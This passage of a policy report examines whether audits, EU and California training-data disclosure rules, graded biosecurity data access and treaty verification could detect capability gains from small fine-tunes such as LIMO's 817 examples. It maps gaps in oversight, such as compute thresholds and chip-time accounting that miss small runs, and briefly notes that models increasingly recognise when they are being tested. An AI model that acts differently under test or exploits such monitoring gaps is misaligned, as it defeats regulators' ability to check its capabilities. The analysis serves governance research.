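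There is good reason to doubt that the trace would show how large a gain was. The LIMO examples helped one Qwen model far more than an older one. Yet both models might well show the same traces of competition mathematics, since both trained on the same text. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have run the comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this kind of research, makes the related warning that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information inside a network.

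An auditor could still use the trace to choose which test to run. If it pointed to geometry, the auditor in the first example could give the model the 200 geometry questions instead of the general exam. Combining the methods seems more promising than using either alone, though it would fail when training on one subject improves another, as in the DNA problem.

Very small changes to the weights are probably easier to locate and test, but not necessarily easier to explain. A small adapter can alter the activations in only a few directions, so the auditor has less to search. The auditor can also switch the adapter off and see which abilities disappear. But a small change can produce a large effect by activating mechanisms already in the model, and the auditor then has to understand those mechanisms to explain the effect. Small changes may also leave weaker traces. Minder and colleagues found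 weaker traces when they trained on fewer examples, although the models had also learned less.

### What the auditor needs access to

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Before-and-after test | Answers from both models |
| The same test with fine-tuning | Both sets of weights, or a service that will fine-tune both models |
| Comparing token scores | Scores for the whole vocabulary from both models, which must divide text into the same tokens |
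| Comparing activations | Activations from both models, which in practice usually means both sets of weights |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | One set of weights, suitable data and a large computing budget |

A company that runs a fine-tuning service has all of this, but an outside auditor who can query a commercial model probably can't get its full token scores.

The auditor also needs to know that the "before" model is genuine. If a developer trained a model on the 800 problems and then presented the result as the original, comparing it with a later version would not reveal that training. A fingerprint of the original weights, recorded before any fine-tuning, would help rule this out.

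An older version of the model may also work for the comparison. Minder and colleagues repeated their analysis on ten models fine-tuned on false facts, comparing each with the base model from which the developer had made the chat assistant. The difference then also included all the chat training, but the agent did about as well as in the original analysis. In those models, though, the narrow fine-tuning came last and used only documents about the false facts.

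## What do disclosure laws reveal about fine-tuning?

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires access to both versions, which most regulators don't have. They are more likely to have the developer's description of the training data, which the European Union and California both require developers to publish. To see how much a regulator could learn from this description, suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on the 817 LIMO examples and has to comply with each law.

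### What developers must publish in Europe

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content. A provider is the company or other body that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must use.

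The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright holders who want to know whether a developer trained on their work. The Commission also mentions data protection, discrimination, scientific research and fair competition. Detecting new capabilities isn't among the aims, so it would be unfair to call the law a failure for not doing it.

The form covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, so the 817 examples do belong in it. How much the provider must disclose about them depends on where they came from:

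| Part of the form | What the provider must disclose | What a reader might learn about the 817 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | For text, one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion | Nothing, if the total stays in the same range |
| Public datasets | Names and links for "large" datasets, and a general description of the rest | That the data includes mathematics |
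| Commercially licensed data | Whether there is any, and its type, such as text or images | That it is text |
| Other private datasets from third parties | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | That the data includes mathematics |
| Scraped websites | A description of the content, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The name of the source, if it is a large one |
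| AI-generated data | The names of the models that wrote it | That DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of the solutions |
| Other sources | A description, for example of work by paid annotators | That human experts wrote some of the solutions |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type in the training set. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, that threshold is 300 billion tokens. The LIMO dataset is about 37,000 times smaller than that, so the provider wouldn't have to name LIMO.

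The entry for AI-generated data is the most informative. An auditor who sees that a much stronger reasoning model wrote some of the examples has grounds to test the fine-tuned model's reasoning. Knowing the teacher model's name also helps with subliminal learning, because the auditor can test the teacher directly. But if the provider downloaded the AI-written examples as a public dataset, they belong under public datasets, where a general description may be enough.

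To protect trade secrets, the Commission chose not to require providers to disclose the exact mix of their data or details of how they curate it. That is a reasonable compromise for copyright purposes, but it leaves out much of what made the LIMO examples effective. The best and worst solutions to the same problems could have identical descriptions on the form.

Reinforcement learning fits the form even less well. The total size refers to the data before training, when the rollouts don't exist yet. The entry for AI-generated data covers the outputs of "another AI model", which seems to exclude a model's own attempts at a problem. A provider who repeated the run on the sail problem could apparently comply by describing one short word problem, without mentioning the 1.9 million answers.

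### When the original developer adds the examples

If a provider fine-tunes a model it has already put on the market, the Commission treats the result as the same model. The provider must update the summary if the new data makes it out of date. According to the Commission's FAQ, updates are due every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a "materially significant" change to the summary.

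This test concerns the summary's content, and a model can change a great deal while its summary stays accurate. If the summary already mentions mathematics problems with worked solutions, the provider could reasonably conclude that adding 817 more requires no update. Even if an update were required, the model could be in use for months before the update appeared.

The provider might instead release the fine-tuned model as a new version. One summary can cover several versions if its content would be the same for all of them. Otherwise, the new version's summary needs to cover only the data used to turn the original model into the new one, with a link to the original's summary.

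A separate summary would be much more useful to an auditor. The 817 examples would make up the whole dataset instead of a tiny part of it. The provider would report the size as "under 1 billion tokens", and if the examples came from a public dataset, the provider would have to name it, because it would easily exceed 3% of the public data. Whether the auditor gets a separate summary or only the first one, unchanged, may depend on how generally the provider worded the first.

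### When another company does the fine-tuning

A different company that downloads the model and fine-tunes it has to publish a summary only if it becomes the provider of the modified model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute, and it expects most fine-tuning to fall below this threshold.

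The threshold is about 600 times the share of computation calculated for *Deep Ignorance* and 600,000 times the share for LIMO. Assuming that the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a company would need about 500 million examples like LIMO's to reach the threshold. Even a fine-tune as large as the K2 flagship's, at 330 billion tokens, would use only about a fifteenth of the computation needed.

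If a company doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation went into the original model, the guidelines instead use a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk (the most advanced ones) and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. The updates in the sail run used at most 53 exaFLOP, about one six-hundredth of the lower figure.

Above the threshold, the company must publish a summary of the data it used for the modification and name the model it started from. Below it, the company doesn't count as a provider and doesn't have to publish a summary. The original provider doesn't have to report the data either, because it didn't do the fine-tuning. The 817 examples would therefore not appear in any summary, however much they improved the model.

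For copyright, a high threshold makes some sense, because a company that trains on very little text is unlikely to have used many people's work. The guidelines similarly state that a modification this large will probably have used a significant amount of data. But the threshold is also meant to indicate a significant change in the model, and the small-data experiments are strong evidence that computation is a poor measure of such change.

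The Commission says that its guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also describes the one-third figure as indicative, which leaves some room to argue that a smaller fine-tune with a large effect should count. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes later guidance in which a modifier's duties may depend on how much it changed the model and how much control it has over the result. For now, though, the company with 817 examples can expect no duty to disclose them.

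The one-third rule could also change. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives dates in April and July 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but the Commission's page dates them to July 2025. Mayer Brown mentions no change to the one-third rule, and its account of the Act's 2026 amendments includes no change to the training summary.

Some models fall outside these rules. A model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations for the *Deep Ignorance* models and about $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ for the largest protein model, by the rule of thumb for training compute. The protein model also doesn't generate language. So these models would probably need no summary, either before or after someone trained them on the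 missing biology.

Customers of a fine-tuning service are in much the same position as the company that downloads a model. They will almost certainly stay below the one-third threshold. The form's section on data from a provider's users excludes data that customers supply to fine-tune a model for their own purposes. The service provider can still inspect the examples, but the public won't learn about them from a summary.

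### What the published summaries look like

Few companies had published a summary by early 2026. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. A wider search found four from smaller developers. They also assessed a Microsoft document that resembled the official form but wasn't labelled as a summary under the Act.

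They graded the five documents against 242 checks, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. Each check earned a full mark, half a mark or nothing, and the more important checks carried more weight. The transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score covers how easily people can find and understand the information.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
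|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's document omitted whole sections of the form. Asked whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft replied that it follows the relevant laws on personal information, which doesn't answer the question.

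A developer can get a high grade by filling in the form well without revealing much. Bria AI's summary got full marks in most sections, but the company reported training only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about that. Blankvoort and colleagues graded what the developers had written, so an A also can't establish that a developer listed everything it used. The grades depend on some judgement too. One person scored each document and a second then checked the scores with the first, so the lack of recorded disagreement isn't strong evidence that two independent graders would agree.

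The Bielik summary is the closest real case to the imagined fine-tune, because it describes the model as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. Its developers used an optional comments field to say that the data covers Polish and EU law and administration and includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. An auditor could use this to choose tests, for example on Polish law. However, the summary lost marks because it refers readers to separate papers for its public data sources.

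Hugging Face made SmolLM3 by modifying an older model, but the SmolLM3 summary gives no details of that model. Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure whether the law required those details, so they didn't deduct marks for the omission. If someone had added a capability to the older model, the summary would contain no record of it.

In March 2026, the same researchers reported that the leading developers still hadn't published summaries. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they argue that well-funded companies have no excuse when small open-source teams have published them.

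### Enforcement since August 2026

At the time, developers faced little pressure to comply, because the Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules. Its AI Office gained that power on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office can now request technical documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrections and issue fines. The maximum fine for a missing summary is 15 million euros or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

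The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, the office sent one set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries and hadn't taken part in informal talks with it, asking for the summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with copyright law. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives a similar figure, but for all the requests combined, including those about safety.

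A request like this comes before any formal investigation and doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. It may still lead to many more summaries, but they won't necessarily be accurate. The Commission says the AI Office will check whether providers have filled in the form correctly but won't check whether they trained on particular content, so the office has no routine way to discover that a provider left out 817 examples.

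The EU may eventually require more. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) describes a consultation on copyright law whose options include record-keeping duties and independent audits. The Commission hasn't said it favours either. Auditors working under such a law would presumably look for protected works, so they might have access to the fine-tuning data but no reason to check what the model learned from it.

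### California's test is the effect on the model

California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California, including systems released as far back as 2022. It exempts some uses, such as national security.

The law is much better suited to small fine-tunes than the EU's rules are. A developer must publish documentation before releasing a system or a "substantial modification" of one, which the law defines as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance. The definition includes the results of fine-tuning and has no compute threshold. A company that downloads a model, fine-tunes it on 817 examples and offers it to the public would probably have to publish documentation, because a 40-point gain on AIME would be hard to call immaterial.

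The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets. Its twelve items include the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (which can be a general range), when the developer first used the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The developer must also explain how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, which is the closest either law comes to requiring a description of what the system is supposed to learn from the data.

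The developer has to state the purpose of the data but doesn't have to measure its effect. The developer also has to judge whether the change is material. An entry could accurately describe a few hundred worked problems as meant to improve mathematical reasoning, even if they hardly improved the model. Someone who fine-tunes a model for private use wouldn't have to publish anything.

Some developers consider even this much disclosure excessive. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

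### Using a summary to choose a test

A regulator with an honest and reasonably specific summary of the LIMO fine-tune could learn that the new data was mathematics, that there was little of it, and that a stronger model had written some of the solutions. These facts would suggest testing the model on mathematics, though they wouldn't be enough to predict how much it had improved.

EU regulators can also request the technical documentation, which describes the training process, data and computing resources in more detail than the public summary. But the Commission exempts many open models from keeping this documentation, unless they pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations. Training a 32-billion-parameter model like LIMO's on 15 trillion tokens would take about $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so its provider could qualify for the exemption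 by releasing it under a suitable open licence.

The AI Office could also test the model before and after fine-tuning, which could reveal gains from examples the developer hadn't disclosed. A summary of the training data can help the office decide to test mathematics, but it would give no reason to test biology if the data had improved the model's biology skills instead, as the DNA problem did.

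## Can regulators limit capabilities by restricting data?

Disclosure laws require developers to describe their training data, but a regulator who wants to prevent a capability might restrict the data itself. The regulator could keep hazardous data away from people who have no good reason to use it, or tell developers what they may train on and then check that they comply.

Restricting data works only if people can't easily get it elsewhere. Nobody could effectively restrict LIMO's 817 problems or the problem about wind on a sail, because textbooks and websites are full of mathematics and programming exercises, and any good teacher can write more.

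### Grading biological data by risk

Some biological data is much harder to get, because measuring how a mutation changes a virus takes a laboratory and trained staff. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Training is cheap by comparison. Maiwald and colleagues' protein model cost less than 80 dollars to train.

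Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much each type could help a model acquire dangerous abilities. In simplified form, the levels are:

| Level | Data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Users whose activity the data provider logs and monitors |
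| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a particular use |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the known natural ones, for families that could cause human pandemics | Users who pass screening in advance |

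Most data would be at level 0. An estimated 1% would be restricted, according to *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal.

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure system that holds the data. They would send their code to it, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, though not for large AI training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop scientists from taking away the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data, because someone could otherwise leave with a model that had learned from it.

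An independent US Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them.

The rules would cover only new data. This is partly because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, nobody can recall hazardous data once it is on the open web. The proposal therefore wouldn't have prevented the 80-dollar fine-tune, because most of the viral sequences used in it are already public. Maiwald co-wrote both the proposal and the fine-tuning paper, and so presumably knows this. The rules are better suited to preventing a fine-tune that needs measurements no laboratory has made yet.

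### Who supports graded access, and who might object

There is broad support for controlling some data, but no sign that 100 researchers have approved these five levels. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework for governing certain biological data. Bloomfield and colleagues claim only that the researchers, who were connected with a 2025 anniversary conference at Asilomar in California, endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a shorter article in *Science* by an overlapping group, calls what they endorsed an "entreaty".

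*Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) also favours managed access, for partly different reasons. Judd argues that American biological data is scattered among incompatible systems, which harms both innovation and security. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly expect that common standards could improve the data available to legitimate researchers.

The main drawback of restricting data is the harm to open science. US guidance asks federally funded researchers to put their data in open repositories, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The guidance already makes exceptions for privacy and sensitive data, so graded access would extend an existing principle. Even so, delays could be serious. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that committees controlling access to human genetic data in the US can take months to decide, and that scientists have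 found some decisions arbitrary. Monitoring scientists would also reduce their privacy, since the suggested measures include recording how they type at level 3 and using facial recognition at level 4.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by an admirer of the proposal, examines how it would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but scientists may need to share data to find out whether there is one.

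A technical objection is that a model may not need the restricted data. Bloomfield and colleagues based the levels on the assumption that a model learns dangerous abilities mainly from closely related data, and they say they would have to revise the scheme if models could generalise well enough from other data. They also note that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and spread, without the laboratory measurements placed at the higher levels.

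The protein experiments add to this worry, because training on non-viral proteins improved results on viral ones while using only level 0 data. But training Wei and colleagues' model on related viruses did little to improve its results on a genus it had never seen. The proposal is therefore more likely to work for a new kind of virus than for a close relative of a familiar one.

### A rule on 90% of the training data

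When data is already public, or anyone could write it, a regulator can only tell developers not to train on it. Rival governments might agree to such a rule by treaty, but each would want to check that the other was complying.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check compliance: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They analyze only large-scale AI development, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. That scope includes a rule on 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule on 100%, because a developer could break the stricter rule with a small amount of computing.

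They don't claim that anyone can verify the 90% rule today, since much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested. Even if it worked perfectly, 1.5 trillion tokens of a 15-trillion-token dataset would fall outside the rule, enough to hold the LIMO examples about 180,000 times over. A rule covering 99.9999% would still leave out 15 million tokens, nearly twice the 8.2 million assumed for LIMO.

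More precise measurement would help only up to a point. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may be unable to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. They define large-scale use as starting at roughly 2,000 chips for two months (2.9 million chip-hours), whereas restoring the protein model's skill took at most 20 chip-hours.

They also have a reason not to look closer, because verifying small-scale computing might require inspectors to monitor smaller clusters and even consumer hardware, which Baker and colleagues regard as a possible route to government overreach.

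### A draft treaty and its thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist.

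The draft sets three limits on computation, counted in arithmetic operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above $10^{24}$ operations | Prohibited |
| Above $10^{23}$, if it modifies an existing model | Prohibited |
| Above $10^{22}$ | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Below $10^{22}$ | No approval or monitoring |

Before any run that needs approval, the developer must give inspectors access to all the training data and code. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and they can ask for copies of the model during training. This access would give them far more information than any disclosure law.

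The draft would also cover far more fine-tuning than the EU's rules. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the draft's threshold of $10^{22}$ operations is about a hundredth of the EU's one-third threshold. Fine-tuning that model on 330 billion tokens, as many as the K2 flagship's fine-tune used, would take about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations and need approval under the draft.

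The small runs would not. By the usual rule of thumb, or the researchers' own figures where they give them, the largest estimates are:

| Fine-tune | Operations | Fraction of the monitoring threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sail problem, updates up to the best score | $5.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 1/190 |
| LIMO, ten passes with every example at full length | $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 1/390 |
| Protein model, viral skill restored | $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 1/420 |
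| *Deep Ignorance*, longest attack | $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 1/790 |

A developer could legally do all of these on unmonitored chips without telling anyone. The draft allows groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about 500,000 dollars and would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations.

A fine-tune of LIMO's model would need about five million examples of LIMO's length to reach the threshold. If those included LIMO's 817 examples, an inspector who sampled 4,000 would have about an even chance of drawing at least one of them. Even with full access to the data, the inspector would therefore still have to recognise which examples matter.

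Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. They chose to limit training computation instead because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and because they think small training runs are unlikely to be dangerous with 2025 methods.

They admit that an innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning computation would be a major risk to the agreement, and that there could be little warning of it. The draft therefore bans research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or reduce the computation needed to train it. Its definition of training methods includes data curation, so finding 817 unusually effective problems might itself become illegal. The treaty's technical body would decide whether LIMO's gain was significant enough to count.

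The draft would severely limit open research, since countries couldn't fund, publish or teach the work it prohibits. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary here because better algorithms would otherwise make up for the limits on computation.

### Checking what researchers and developers are doing

Verifying a research ban is a different task from measuring a training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify such a ban, some of which would also apply to fine-tuning.

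The most direct way to enforce limits on training data is to review the data. An agreement might limit how much AI-generated text it contains, which models may write that text, or which subjects the text covers, and inspectors could then run classifiers on the data. Companies already filter training data for their own purposes, such as removing illegal images, but outsiders rarely verify this. Inspectors would first need a proof of training data, and Scher thinks Choi and colleagues' methods for this need more research before anyone can use them. He also expects that prohibited improvements in data will be hard to define.

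The effect of a data limit would depend heavily on its wording. In one of Scher's examples, an agreement might allow no more than 5% of a model's training data to be computer code and also require a low score on tests of AI research. If the limit covered all the data the model had ever trained on, 15 trillion tokens could include 750 billion tokens of code, and a few hundred extra programming problems would make no difference. If it applied to each training run separately, a fine-tune on those problems would be 100% code and break the rule, but so would every harmless fine-tune on programming. Regulators would have to rely mainly on the required test, and Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

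In AI-assisted code review, a program would read the code, experiment logs and research documents of companies likely to break the ban. To protect trade secrets, it could report only suspected violations. The review might catch a new training algorithm, but LIMO used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the sail run used a published algorithm. They were unusual in their choice of data, so a review of the code alone would probably find nothing wrong. The experiment logs would be more useful if they recorded a jump in test scores.

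A whistleblower can explain why a company chose its data, which regulators could not learn by measuring a training run. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers financial rewards and asylum. He cites the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. Whistleblowing intrudes little on privacy and needs no new technology. But Baker and colleagues point out that its success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A single engineer could fine-tune a model on 800 problems, so there may be nobody else to report it.

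Inspectors could also re-run selected parts of a declared job, as in Choi and colleagues' protocol. The draft treaty includes this method, though Scher's list doesn't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how re-running would help a data centre account for its chips' time and show that too little is left over for a prohibited run. The inspectors would need computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

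Accounting for chip time works well for catching a training run that needs months, but it would have to be almost perfect to catch a small fine-tune. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s could account for 99.9% of their time, the missing 0.1% would be 240 chip-hours a day, enough to restore the protein model's skill twelve times.

Inspectors could also test models for unexplained gains in ability. If an agreement has stopped research and limited computation, models shouldn't be improving, so a higher score would suggest a violation. Scher cautions that such a result could justify only further investigation, because models increasingly recognise when they're being tested and researchers can't reliably predict how training affects ability. Without such an agreement, the tests would be much less informative, because developers improve their models all the time.

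### Comparing what regulators could control

A regulator doesn't have to focus on data. The table compares the main options by what they could do about a small fine-tune.

| What the regulator controls | Small fine-tunes it could catch or prevent | Who could run it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to hazardous data | Those that need data nobody has published | Data holders, under a public board | Slower research and monitoring of scientists |
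| What developers train on | Declared ones with recognisable prohibited content | Inspectors who can see the data | Exposure of personal data and trade secrets |
| Amount of computation | None of the examples above | Data centres and inspectors | Monitoring of computers, which grows as the threshold falls |
| Release or use of changed models | Those that improve a skill the tests cover | Developers, fine-tuning services or a testing agency | Delay and access to unreleased models |
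| Access to weights | Those by outsiders who can't get a copy | The developer that holds the weights | Less open research |

Limits on computation have the clearest numerical thresholds, and they suit the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips. A limit low enough to catch the sail run would put a great deal of ordinary computing under supervision. Regulators would also have to keep lowering the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, or to about 1/27 after three years. They say that monitoring consumer computers would be wrong even if it were possible.

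Testing the changed model is the most direct way to find out whether it can now do something important. A rule could borrow California's trigger, an update that materially changes performance, and require a test instead of a description. But someone would have to test the model to know whether the change is material. It might be more practical to require a short set of tests after every fine-tune of a widely used model, and a longer set if any score changes sharply.

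Such tests would catch LIMO's fine-tune if they included hard mathematics. They would probably miss gains in subjects they don't cover, and they can't be run on a model that someone keeps private. The risk that they expose secrets may be manageable. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run a test without showing each other their data, for safety evaluations with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, so the feature might not be secure enough for use between rival governments.

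Controlling access to a model's weights can stop outsiders from fine-tuning it, whatever data they have, but it doesn't stop the developer from doing so. It also can't protect models whose weights are already public, which the draft treaty accepts that people will keep using. Weights that are still private could be stolen, and Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips might eventually keep the weights encrypted, so that only approved chips could run the model.

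Restricting weights would also hurt the research that regulators rely on. The *LIMO* and one-problem experiments used models with published weights, and without such models outsiders would have found it much harder to learn how little data can produce a large gain. A narrower policy would control only specialised models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from NTI\|bio, a biosecurity programme, to grade access to biological AI tools by risk, and presents it as a complement to grading the data.

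### Why keep data rules at all?

Rules on data are most valuable after someone has published a model's weights. From then on, nobody can test every modified copy or watch every computer that could run one, and the cost of computing won't stop many people if 80 dollars is typical. Regulators can still restrict the data. When it is hazardous, expensive to produce and held by a few laboratories, supervising those laboratories is much easier than supervising everyone who owns a suitable chip.

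Restricting data could also make it safer to release model weights, if developers leave a dangerous subject out of a model and outsiders can't get the data to teach it. Bloomfield and colleagues make this argument for their data levels, which would restrict a small share of biological data in exchange for fewer restrictions on models. Their argument is supported by evidence that teaching a model something new takes far more material than eliciting what it already knows, because someone who needs thousands of laboratory measurements can't replace them with a few well-chosen exercises.

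Rules on training data can help in more modest ways. They would stop developers who intend to obey the law, and a clear ban would give employees a specific violation to report. If developers must also show inspectors their training data, the inspectors can choose better tests.

### Why not rely on them?

A rule on data controls an ability only if the ability depends on that data. A model that already knows a subject may become much better at it after training on only a handful of examples, or on a problem from another subject. Data rules can't prevent this without banning ordinary teaching material. They also don't cover dangerous information that someone puts in a model's prompt.

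A data rule can also burden scientists who follow it without stopping a government that intends to cheat. The scientists would wait for approval and accept monitoring, while the government could fine-tune a model on a few unregistered chips. Inspectors would see accurate records from everyone who chose to keep them, so the agreement might look more effective than it was.

LIMO's 817 examples would be legal under nearly all of these proposals. They might break a strict limit on AI-generated text, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of the solutions, but human experts could have written those instead.
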